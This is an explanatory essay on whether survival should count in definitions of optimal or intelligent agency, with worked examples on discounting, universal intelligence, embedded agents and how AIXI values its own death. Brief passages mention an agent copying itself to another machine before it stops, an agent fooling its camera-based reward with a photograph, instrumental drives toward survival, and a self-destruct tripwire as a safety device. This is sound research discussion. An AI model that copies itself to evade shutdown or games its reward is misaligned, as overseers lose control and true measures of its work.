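# Should survival be part of the definition of optimal or highly capable agency?

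## What optimality, capability and destruction mean for an agent

In artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Examples include people, companies, robots, AI systems and, as a very simple case, thermostats. Researchers who study agents in general usually rate them by how much reward they collect or whether they reach their goals, and an optimal agent is one that no other agent could outperform by that measure. Survival is not counted separately. The only penalty for an agent that destroys itself is losing the reward it would have collected later.

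This may not be a large enough penalty. People don't usually call an animal clever if it gets itself killed, and some researchers define intelligence or agency by the ability to stay in existence. But a mine-clearing robot that blows up along with the mine may have done its job perfectly. Much of the disagreement is about what the words mean, so the standard definitions come first.

### Actions, rewards and the weight of the future

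The usual set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from reward and punishment. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its history so far. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game. Each round, the player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads when tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

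The value of a policy is the expected total of its future rewards. Over an endless future that total may be infinite, so most definitions give later rewards less weight. The common way is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight shrinks at each step:

V = (1 − γ) × expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The (1 − γ) in front only rescales the sum, so that a steady reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows other weightings, as long as the weights are non-negative and have a finite sum.) Legg and Hutter calculate that, with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. They put this agent's effective horizon, the distance beyond which it hardly plans, at 1/(1 − γ), or 20 steps. That is a rule of thumb, since about 36% of the total weight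 lies beyond step 20. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses a stricter definition, in which the horizon is the smallest number of steps after which no more than a chosen small share of the weight remains. For a share of 5%, the same agent has a horizon of 59 steps.

*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, offers three interpretations of the discount factor γ: an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to keep the sum finite. The second bears on survival, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) gives the derivation. If an agent faces a known, constant hazard λ, its chance of lasting t steps is e^(−λt), which equals γ^t when γ = e^(−λ). An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore weights its future just as an agent without any impatience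 would if it had a one-in-ten chance of ending at every step. The standard definition may thus already include some mortality, but only at a fixed rate that the agent's actions cannot change.

### Traps and destruction

In an ergodic environment, the agent can get back to any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues point out that much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity, and that this assumption rules out real danger. A non-ergodic environment can contain traps, such as a locked room with no key, from which the agent can never regain the value it could have had before. Destruction is the extreme case, an event after which the agent can no longer act or affect its rewards.

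*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death in two ways. In the first, the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. In the second, the agent enters a state that it never leaves, where the same observation and reward repeat for ever. The paper proves that an agent which maximises value behaves identically under both definitions if the reward in the death state is 0. An agent whose model of the world stops at its death therefore acts as if being dead gave a reward of exactly 0, even though nobody specified that reward. Whether 0 is a bad outcome depends on the rewards for staying alive.

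Cohen and colleagues do not settle on a definition of destruction. It might mean that all future rewards are 0, or that future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions, but they see problems with choosing either. For instance, an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops operating, and under some theories of personal identity it would not have been destroyed. They can leave the question open because their theorems hold for any definition. But anyone who wants to make survival part of the definition of optimality has to decide whether an agent survives when only its copy is still running.

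Older formal definitions tend to treat the length of an agent's life as given. *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and outlook of AI, describes a robot with a single life of T steps, where T may or may not be known in advance. It defines an optimal AI as one that makes the best possible use of its experience to maximise expected reward up to T. The formula has no separate term for the robot's destruction, so a robot that wrecks itself at step 50 of 1,000 just receives no reward for the remaining 950 steps.

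### Being optimal, being capable, staying alive

Optimality is relative to a goal, an environment (or a set of them) and a way of adding up rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues show how much the way of adding up rewards matters, using a small environment in which the agent starts with three choices. The first is best if only the next five steps count, the second if future rewards are discounted by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step, and the third if the criterion is long-run average reward.

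Capability differs from optimality and is roughly the range of things an agent can do. With fair coins, the optimal policy in the coin game is to guess one head every time, but that policy is useless for anything else. Legg and Hutter also describe an enormously complicated environment in which the reward is maximal whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. Cohen and colleagues remark that even an agent stuck in a trap is finally acting optimally, because the best possible policy from inside the trap would do just as poorly. Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", describes capability in this broader sense.

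Neither property guarantees survival, as another example from Legg and Hutter shows. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player dead. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter consider "Yes" the most intelligent choice given what the player knew, though not the most successful one.

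Surviving also differs from wanting to survive, where "wanting" is shorthand for a disposition and implies no feelings. Survival is an outcome, and a stone can survive without any such disposition. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable test for the disposition. An agent has survival preferences if it picks the action with the highest probability of survival, and it is risk neutral if it picks the action with the highest expected reward. Both rules often lead to the same action, so one cautious choice does not show which rule the agent follows.

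### A safe job and a risky job

Suppose an agent must choose between two jobs and stay in the one it chooses. The safe job gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The risky job gives a reward of 1 per step, but after each step there is a 10% chance that the agent is destroyed and receives 0 from then on. The agent knows all of this, so it has nothing to learn.

The safe job has a value of 0.5 at every discount factor. In the risky job, the reward at step t arrives only if the agent has come through t chances of destruction, which has probability 0.9^t. Its value is therefore

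(1 − γ) × (1 + 0.9γ + (0.9γ)² + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.9γ)

| Discount factor γ | Horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Safe job | Risky job | Better job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.5 | 0.909 | risky |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.526 | risky |
| about 0.909 | 11 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.092 | safe |

The switch happens because each step in the risky job earns an extra 0.5 but loses, on average, a tenth of future rewards. At γ = 0.9, the safe job's future rewards total 4.5 before rescaling, so the average loss is 0.45, slightly less than the gain. At γ = 0.99, they total 49.5, so the average loss is 4.95, almost ten times the gain.

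When γ is close to the value at which the better job changes, small details of the set-up can determine which job is better. If the agent were destroyed before being paid rather than after, the risky job would be worth a tenth less, and at γ = 0.9 its value would fall to 0.474, below that of the safe job. With no discounting and a fixed number of steps, the risky job has the higher expected total for up to 16 steps, and the safe job does for 17 or more.

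A simpler score, reward per step while alive, gives the risky job 1 and the safe job 0.5 at every discount factor. At γ = 0.9 this ranks the jobs correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference, since their true values differ by about 5%. At γ = 0.99 it ranks them incorrectly, since the safe job is then worth more than five times as much. The score would stay the same if the chance of destruction rose from 10% to 50%, although the value of the risky job at γ = 0.9 would fall to 0.18. An evaluator could produce this score unintentionally by averaging over the steps in a log, which gets no more entries from an agent once it is destroyed, or by starting a fresh copy after each failure and continuing the count.

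The agent that takes the risky job at γ = 0.9 is more puzzling. It is optimal, even though it lasts ten steps on average and has about a 35% chance of outliving its tenth step and a 12% chance of outliving its twentieth. Unlike the player shot over a $10 note, it knew the odds. If something is wrong with this agent, the fault doesn't seem to lie in its competence, because raising γ to 0.99 makes it take the safe job without making it any better at predicting or planning. The higher γ changes how much the future counts, which is part of the agent's goal.

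### Three readings of the claim

"Survival belongs in the definition of optimal agency" can mean several things, and people who agree with the sentence may disagree about which.

On the mildest reading, survival is a consequence of pursuing goals well. An agent must survive to pursue almost any goal, so a good definition of goal pursuit already covers survival without a separate clause. (The thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, generalises this.) Jarne Ornia and colleagues study agents with a budget that rises with rewards and falls with losses. An agent whose budget reaches zero has to stop. The designer asks only for the largest total reward, yet under some conditions the agent prefers the action with the better chance of survival to the one with the higher expected reward.

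The same framework can also make the riskier choice optimal. For example, an AI assistant might have one answer left to give and a user whose remaining patience is worth 10 points. A moderate answer gains 10 points with 90% probability and otherwise loses 20, while a very detailed one gains 10 with 95% probability and otherwise loses 100. If losses were uncapped, the moderate answer would have the higher expected reward, 7 against 4.5. But the agent can lose only the 10 points it holds, so the detailed answer has the higher expected reward, 9 against 8. An agent that is cautious only because caution serves its goal will therefore stop being cautious when it no longer does. In the job example, an agent with γ = 0.99 moves to the risky job once the pay there exceeds about 5.45 per step, whereas an agent with survival preferences would never move.

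A stricter reading requires any score to account for survival. The weak form requires the score to fall when destruction becomes likelier, which reward per step while alive fails to do. The strong form sets a minimum chance of survival that no amount of reward can override. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) formalises the strong form. Each action has a probability of continuing, which multiplies the discount factor just as 0.9 does above. The agent maximises reward subject to a minimum probability of still being active at a random moment whose distribution matches the discounting. "Survival" here is a modelling device, so a simulated walker that strains a joint may lose continuation probability without breaking. At γ = 0.9 the risky job has a 47% chance of survival by this measure, so any higher minimum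 excludes it, even at a reward of a million per step.

They also prove that, once someone sets a fixed penalty for violating the floor, the constrained problem has the same solution as an ordinary one with a constant bonus for every step survived. This blurs the line between survival as a condition and survival as a goal. Much then depends on whether the floor or the penalty stays fixed when the stakes go up.

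The most ambitious reading treats survival as the aim by which agents should be judged. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) says that the fundamental goal of living systems is to maintain their own existence, and bases its account of agency on that goal. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whose definition Legg and Hutter quote, described intelligence as the abilities required for "survival and advancement within a particular culture". The standard mathematics can accommodate survival as an aim, since *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows that the problem of surviving reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a particular reward function. But that makes survival one possible goal among many, so this reading needs a further argument for judging agents with other goals by whether they survive. It would also count the short-lived agent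 in the risky job as a poor agent, whatever the discount factor or rate of pay.

A definition that includes survival also has to specify whose survival matters. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Survival Game" modeled on natural selection, in which the members of a species enter a room one by one and answer a question. Anyone who answers wrongly vanishes, but the species passes if a single member survives, so it can succeed even when nearly all its members perish. The paper then measures intelligence by counting a subject's failed attempts before a correct answer. The subject has to keep trying until it finds one, so this measure doesn't account for destruction. Legg and Hutter, discussing tests of animal intelligence, point out that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent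 life on earth. A defender of the survival criterion could answer that bacteria thrive as lineages while individual cells die in vast numbers, but then the definition needs a rule for when the survival of a lineage, or of a copy, counts as the survival of the agent.

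## How formal measures of intelligence treat the agent's own destruction

Anyone who writes a formula for intelligence has to decide what the agent is, which environments count, and what the agent scores for the time after its destruction, whereas a definition in words can leave open whether a copy counts as the agent. Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known formula, universal intelligence, in 2007 as an exact version of their informal definition. Later authors have tried to make it testable or to model the agent as part of the world it acts on.

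### An average over every computable world

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which the formula identifies with its policy, and μ is an environment, which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

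Legg and Hutter chose these weights so that agents would benefit, on average, from preferring simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter accept failures like that of the player shot over a $10 note, as long as good reasoning helps the agent on average across the whole range of environments.

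The formula has no discount factor. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task (looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess), so the formula caps the total reward at 1 and leaves the timing of rewards to each environment. How much an agent loses by being destroyed then depends on how much reward was still to come. If the rewards on offer are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an agent that dies after the tenth misses about a thousandth of the total. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, expect most of the reward to come early in a typical environment, since postponing it generally takes a longer program. If they are right, an agent that dies late would usually lose very little reward.

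Nothing in the formula corresponds to the agent's hardware. The environment receives actions and sends back observations and rewards, but it cannot alter the rule π. It can simulate the agent's death by giving a reward of 0 forever, but the "dead" agent still chooses an action at every step, even though its actions make no difference. A fatal mistake therefore affects the score only as lost reward.

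Suppose only three environments exist, A, B and C. A bold agent earns the full reward in A and B but gets itself destroyed at once in C. A cautious agent earns 0.7 in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 1/4 | 0 (destroyed) | 0.7 |
| Weighted total | | 0.75 | 0.7 |

The bold agent wins with 0.75, the same score it would have received if it had stayed intact in C but found no reward there. The result depends on the weights, because the bold agent's score is 1 minus the weight of the environments that kill it, and it stays ahead as long as that weight is below 0.3. On a different reference machine, C might have the shortest program. If C had weight 1/2 and A had weight 1/4, the bold agent would score 0.5 and lose.

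The agent also gets a fresh start in each environment. Legg and Hutter mention that a tester who works through environments from the simplest upwards would have to reset the agent each time, to stop it from learning the order. A reset also revives an agent that has been destroyed. Suppose each agent has a single life and meets environments at random, with the weights in the table as probabilities. The bold agent's expected reward is still 0.75 from the first draw, but from two draws it is only 1.31, against 1.4 for the cautious agent, and it never exceeds 3 however long the series. A defender of the formula could correctly reply that such a series is itself a computable environment, so the sum already includes it, with its rewards scaled down to fit under the cap. But the formula gives one-life worlds only the weight set by their program length.

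### A test without dead ends

Nobody can run universal intelligence as a test, because K is uncomputable and the agent's life in each environment never ends. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for people, animals and machines that would give an approximate score whenever the examiner stopped it. They sample a finite number of environments and limit the steps in each. They also replace K with something computable, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of the program's longest response time.

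They assume that no sequence of actions makes an environment stop, so an agent can't end the test by dying. But they don't assume ergodicity, which they call "a strong limitation". They argue that many real environments give no second chance, and that agents that always get one tend to be greedier and less reflective. So far, the test seems to allow traps, which are situations an agent can't recover from.

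A further condition, reward-sensitivity, excludes the worst of these environments. An environment is reward-sensitive for n actions if, after any history, the agent has two possible continuations of the same length, at most n actions long, that bring different total rewards. Going through the wrong door may permanently shut the agent out of the best part of the environment, provided that it can still do better or worse where it ends up. The condition rules out any situation where every course of action brings the same reward from then on. Ordinary draughts fails it, because some positions are lost whatever the player does against a good enough opponent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest fixing this by counting a loss after 45 moves as better than a loss after 25.

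They also require environments to be balanced. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must have an expected total reward of 0. This excludes hostile environments, in which random behaviour tends to earn a negative total.

These conditions permit environments with traps, where a single action can permanently limit the agent's reward. Suppose an agent is in a room with three buttons. One gives a reward of 1, another gives −1, and the third gives 0 and moves the agent permanently to a second room, where the buttons give 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This environment meets every requirement because it never stops, the choice of button always matters, and random pressing averages 0 in both rooms. But an agent that receives 1 per step for ten steps and then presses the third button can never again receive more than 0.1 per step, and over 100 steps it averages at most 0.189 instead of 1.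 If every button in the second room gave 0, the agent would in effect be dead there, and the test would exclude the environment.

So the test keeps traps but removes destruction. One benefit is that every agent gets the same number of steps, so average reward per step is a fair score and avoids the fault of measuring reward per step while alive.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe reward-sensitivity as a practical restriction, because steps spent in a dead end use up testing time without giving the examiner any information. That is a good reason to skip the steps after a fatal move, but the move itself is informative because it helps distinguish careless agents from careful ones. An examiner could keep lethal environments, stop the run at the dead end and enter a score for the remaining steps. With rewards from −1 to 1, someone would have to decide whether 0 is low enough, since random behaviour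 also earns 0. As the test stands, an agent prone to fatal mistakes could get an excellent score because the test excludes environments where it could die.

### Moving the agent into the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) start by objecting that an agent outside its environment is immortal. They warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't recognise that something might alter its memory or hardware. They make the agent part of its environment in stages.

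The first stage limits computing power. AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, would compute forever without acting. Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian introduced in 1995, avoids this by fixing a machine and considering only the programs it can run. At each step the program has a set time, say a hundredth of a second, to produce an action. If it doesn't, the machine takes a default action and the program carries on computing at the next step. The optimal agent is the program with the highest average utility over a chosen set of environments. Orseau and Ring combine bounded optimality with universal intelligence and let the program rewrite itself, within limits on time and memory. Such an agent can be too slow, but the environment still can't alter or destroy it.

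In the next model, called space embedding, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. At each step the agent proposes code for its own next version, and the environment returns the version that will actually run. This may be the proposed code, an altered copy or something useless, so the environment can now destroy the agent. An outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's code, so there is no limit on how much the agent can compute.

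In the last stage, space-time embedding, the environment computes the agent as well. A separate time limit becomes unnecessary, since the world itself determines how much computing the agent gets. Only the initial program needs a limit, a maximum length in bits, which Orseau and Ring compare to the amount of code that programmers are prepared to use. The value equation is then:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

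Here π₁ is the initial program, and πₜ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at step t. The function ρ gives the probability of each next state, so it represents how the world works, or someone's best beliefs about how it works. The utility u is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the history so far, and the weights γₜ add up to 1 over all steps. The most intelligent agent is the permitted initial program with the highest V.

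The equation no longer includes the agent's actions, because the world computes everything that happens after the start. As Orseau and Ring observe, the only real choice is therefore made by the programmers who write π₁, and they are part of the world too. V in effect measures the value of that choice.

Their illustration uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule according to the state of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, part of which forms a pattern they call its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial patch is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest, which may require the patch to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways. The patch need not represent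 the utility function, as long as its behaviour keeps the heart intact.

Once the run begins, the boundary between agent and world can blur, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it started. Orseau and Ring say their framework allows people to discuss what it means for an agent to live and to die, but they leave the question open. In the Game of Life example, the designer answers it by choosing a pattern. If a second heart formed elsewhere on the grid just as a glider hit the original, whether the agent counted as alive would depend on how the designer had written u.

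Embedding also means that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives π a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment must contain the agent's code, because an environment that received only actions could not treat two programs differently when they behaved the same. Similarly, an environment could delete π and spare everything else. No agent could therefore meet a definition that required survival in every environment, so any workable requirement has to refer to a particular world or to an average over worlds.

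### Scoring an agent that can break

Even without such a contrived environment, two programs that choose the same action can fare differently. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), a report from the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an example called the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking the box requires a very long computation. A thermometer in the box detects the agent's heat, and if there is too much, the box destroys its contents. The agent's reward is 0 if it overheats, and otherwise 1 or 10, depending on how many prizes it takes.

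Universal intelligence cannot represent this game, because its environments respond only to the agent's actions, and the heat comes from the computation that produces those actions. In the game, overheating ruins the prizes, but it could also ruin the agent's own processor. The formula therefore also leaves out some of the ordinary ways a machine might destroy itself.

Scoring the agent fairly in such a game seems to require knowing what it could have done. Soares points out that nobody knows how to define this precisely. The evaluator has to find the agent within the world and say which actions were open to it. If the agent and the world are both deterministic, the agent can only do what it does, and there is no settled account of what "would have happened" otherwise. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by comparing initial programs. Soares replies that they still need someone to supply ρ,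 which already contains our beliefs about the world, so their equation reveals little about how an agent could learn about a world that contains it. Orseau and Ring concede part of this, saying that we greatly lack insight into ρ.

Soares has a separate objection to rewards that arrive through the agent's senses. An agent that earns reward whenever its camera shows smiling faces can put a photograph in front of the lens. He would rather score what happens in the world. For instance, an evaluator might count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time, as a measure of how much diamond the agent creates. (The evaluator then has to find the atoms in a model of the world whose physics may be unfamiliar, which he considers an open problem.)

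An agent rewarded through its senses stops receiving reward when it is destroyed, but an agent scored by outcomes in the world can keep scoring. If the score counts diamonds, an agent that builds an automatic diamond factory and then burns out goes on scoring, perhaps faster than one that stays intact and makes diamonds by hand. It loses only the extra diamonds it would have made if it had lasted. Likewise, a mine-clearing robot scored on mines cleared loses nothing if it blows up with the last mine, because there are none left to clear.

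Vanessa Kosoy's post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* also criticizes universal intelligence for assuming an unbreakable agent. She says Orseau and Ring's framework removes this assumption but is too general unless something constrains ρ. Her own proposal starts from a tentative model of how the universe works and considers the computable universes in which that model has held up to some time t, giving more weight to simpler ones. An agent is a property of the universe at time t, such as the contents of a computer's memory, and its score is the expected utility given that property. The property need not persist after t, so the agent can be destroyed.

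The word "given" has two readings, which give fragile agents very different scores. Suppose that half of all universes are sheltered and half are harsh. A fragile program would score 1 in a sheltered universe and 0 in a harsh one, while a robust program would score 1 and 0.8. Fragile programs turn up only in sheltered universes, but robust ones are equally common in both. On the evidential reading, a program's presence is evidence about its universe. Finding a fragile program implies that the universe is sheltered, so the fragile program scores 1 and the robust one 0.9. On the causal reading, we imagine placing the program in a universe regardless of its history. The fragile program then gets no credit for the shelter that allowed it to exist, and the scores are 0.5 and 0.9.

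Kosoy acknowledges that the evidential score favours programs that are likely in good universes. The causal score favours agents that do badly when someone has predicted their choice and set the payoffs accordingly. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* ends with a third version meant to avoid both problems. It defines only maximally intelligent agents, with no agreed way to compare less intelligent ones, and Kosoy notes that the existence of such agents still has to be proved.

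### Survival as an aim, and the limits of an uncomputable score

The embedded measures allow the agent to be destroyed, and the utility function determines how destruction affects its score. In the Game of Life example, Orseau and Ring mention that a designer could also use the number of live cells on the whole grid as the utility. Suppose that one patch keeps its heart throughout and maintains about 100 live cells, while another bursts early, loses its heart and leaves 1,000. The intact patch scores higher under the heart utility, but the burst patch scores about ten times higher under the cell count, even though the equation and the world are the same in both cases. Survival is an aim in the heart example because the designer wrote it into u, as Ring and Orseau did for a survival agent in an earlier paper.

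A supporter of universal intelligence might argue that a definition needn't mention survival. Legg and Hutter make a similar argument about limits on computing resources, which some authors want to include. They call the addition either superfluous or wrong. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition needn't mention them, and if they aren't, it would be odd to deny that an immensely powerful machine was intelligent because it used a lot of computing. Likewise, a mortal agent would already lose value by being destroyed, and a survival clause would make no difference to an indestructible one. This argument has some force once the environment can affect the agent's code and hardware. It works less well for universal intelligence itself, where the agent is indestructible by construction and overheating doesn't reduce its value. Legg and Hutter aren't hostile to survival as a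 mark of intelligence, and they list K. Warwick's definition, "the mental ability to sustain successful life", among those with clear connections to their own.

None of these formulas yields an exact score for a real agent. Orseau and Ring note that even their resource-bounded version has an uncomputable definition, although the optimal agent it defines is a computable program. Legg and Hutter defend uncomputable definitions by comparison with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they had defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The comparison fits destruction fairly well, because Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's ban on dead ends may be reasonable in a test, but in a definition it would make fatal mistakes irrelevant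 to intelligence.

Kosoy takes the opposite view in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*. She argues that natural selection produced human intelligence using limited computing resources, so it must be possible to verify intelligence with limited resources. But selection acted on survival and reproduction, so her argument shows at most that intelligence helped some lineages to persist.

An uncomputable measure can still settle questions that don't depend on the weights. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in one, it has higher universal intelligence on any reference machine. The proof that no embedded agent is best everywhere doesn't use the weights either. The comparison between the bold agent and the cautious one does depend on them, because the winner changes when lethal environments reach 30% of the total weight. Legg and Hutter expect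 the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but they don't prove it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that roughly 16 of the simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. If none of those were lethal, an agent could die at once in every other environment and lose at most 5% of the possible score. If several were lethal (and a button that ends all reward doesn't take many bits to describe), caution could matter more than anything else. The value of caution under this measure therefore depends on the total weight of lethal environments, which is set by the choice of reference machine.

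Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, suggests a different way to choose between definitions, borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that an exact replacement for an everyday concept is more or less satisfactory rather than true or false, and he judged it by its similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it was more useful. By these standards, people's reluctance to call an animal clever if it gets itself killed counts in favour of a survival clause but doesn't decide the matter. The clause would also have to help researchers find general laws or make better predictions. Chen treats testability as a sign of fruitfulness, and the uncomputable measures are weakest on testability.

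After reviewing six definitions, including reward optimisation and adaptation to an environment, he proposes his own in words rather than mathematics. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately, combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Survival is not a separate component. An agent that died would presumably lose only the benefits it could still have gained, which is close to how Legg and Hutter's sum treats death.

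## Theorems on how a reward maximiser values its own death

If death counts only as lost reward, an ideal agent that knows its environment may avoid a fatal action or take it at the first opportunity, depending on where its designer put zero on the reward scale. Martin and colleagues proved this. They also worked out what AIXI, which has to learn its environment, comes to believe about its own chance of dying.

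### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI predicts its next observation and reward by combining the predictions of every program that might be generating them, with more weight on shorter programs. Some programs stop producing output because they halt or get stuck in a loop. No general method can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI has to keep them in the mixture. As a result, its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call this kind of distribution a semimeasure. For instance, if after some action AIXI gives probability 0.6 to a green light, 0.3 to a red light and 0 to everything else, the semimeasure loss is the missing 0.1.

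Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step. If no observation arrives, the agent's policy has no input, so the agent never acts again. This definition can describe any sequence of death risks, because there is always a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

Such a death has the same value as a permanent state with reward 0. To prove this, one can construct a second environment that assigns the original environment's missing probability to a new signal, which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it appears. The value of a policy in the second environment is a sum over possible histories. The terms without the signal are the same as in the original environment, and the terms with it are multiplied by 0, so every policy has the same value in both environments. Martin and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore weigh up its own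 death without explicitly representing death.

### Moving the zero of the reward scale

Suppose the agent knows its environment and one available action brings certain, immediate death. That action has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a nonzero value, the other action is worth more, so the agent never takes the fatal one. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so the agent takes the fatal action immediately.

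A reward maximiser prefers a life with a value of 0.5, for example, to death, which has a value of 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of that life to −0.5, so the agent then prefers death. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. The same would be true here if the designer had included death as a state in the model and subtracted 1 from its reward too, giving −0.5 for life and −1 for death. But when death is only missing probability, it has no reward to subtract from, so its value stays at 0.

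These theorems cover only certain death, but similar reasoning applies to risks. Subtracting c from every reward lowers the value of a policy by

c × (1 − γ) × (P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …)

where Pₜ is the probability that the agent is alive to collect the reward at step t. A policy that keeps the agent alive forever loses the whole of c, and one that kills it at once loses nothing. In the choice between the safe job and the risky job at γ = 0.9, the risky job wins by 0.526 to 0.5. Add 0.1 to every reward received while alive, and the safe job wins by 0.6 to 0.579. A bonus of only about 0.056 per step makes the two equal. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the choice, because 0 stays at 0.)

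A designer could make this mistake with a simple reward function. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step, to make it hurry, and its run ends when it reaches the exit or falls down a shaft. If the exit is 20 steps away and the shaft is 3 steps away, the robot loses 20 points by reaching the exit and 3 by jumping down the shaft. Jumping is the best policy for the rewards it was given, though an engineer who saw it jump might think it incompetent.

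Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Other proposed tripwires need an explicit rule, which a clever agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct would be a significant design challenge. The proposal is also awkward for anyone who treats survival as a sign of intelligence, because the more competent of these agents would tend to die sooner.

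### What an agent learns from having survived

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience. Its estimate correctly falls to zero in an environment where nothing can kill it, but the estimate also falls in dangerous environments.

For every dangerous environment, Martin and colleagues construct a safe twin by scaling up the probabilities of the possible observations until they add up to 1. The twin shows the agent the same things in the same proportions but never kills it. Each time the agent survives a risky step, its belief in the twin grows relative to its belief in the true environment. No observation can reverse this, because the only evidence for the dangerous environment over the twin would be the agent's death, which the agent cannot learn from. Smoke, for example, is not evidence against the twin, which contains just as much of it.

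Suppose an agent initially considers two hypotheses equally likely: each step carries a 10% chance of death, or there is no risk of death. The probability of surviving n steps is 0.9ⁿ under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so after surviving n steps, the agent assigns the first a probability of 0.9ⁿ/(0.9ⁿ + 1).

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky hypothesis | Estimated chance of death at the next step |
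|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the risky hypothesis is true, every entry in the last column should be 10%. The error affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is in the risky job, which pays 1 per step, and doesn't know which hypothesis is true. At the start, it values staying there for good at 0.55, slightly more than the safe job's 0.5. After 20 steps, it values staying at 0.90, but if the job is dangerous, the true value of staying is still 0.09.

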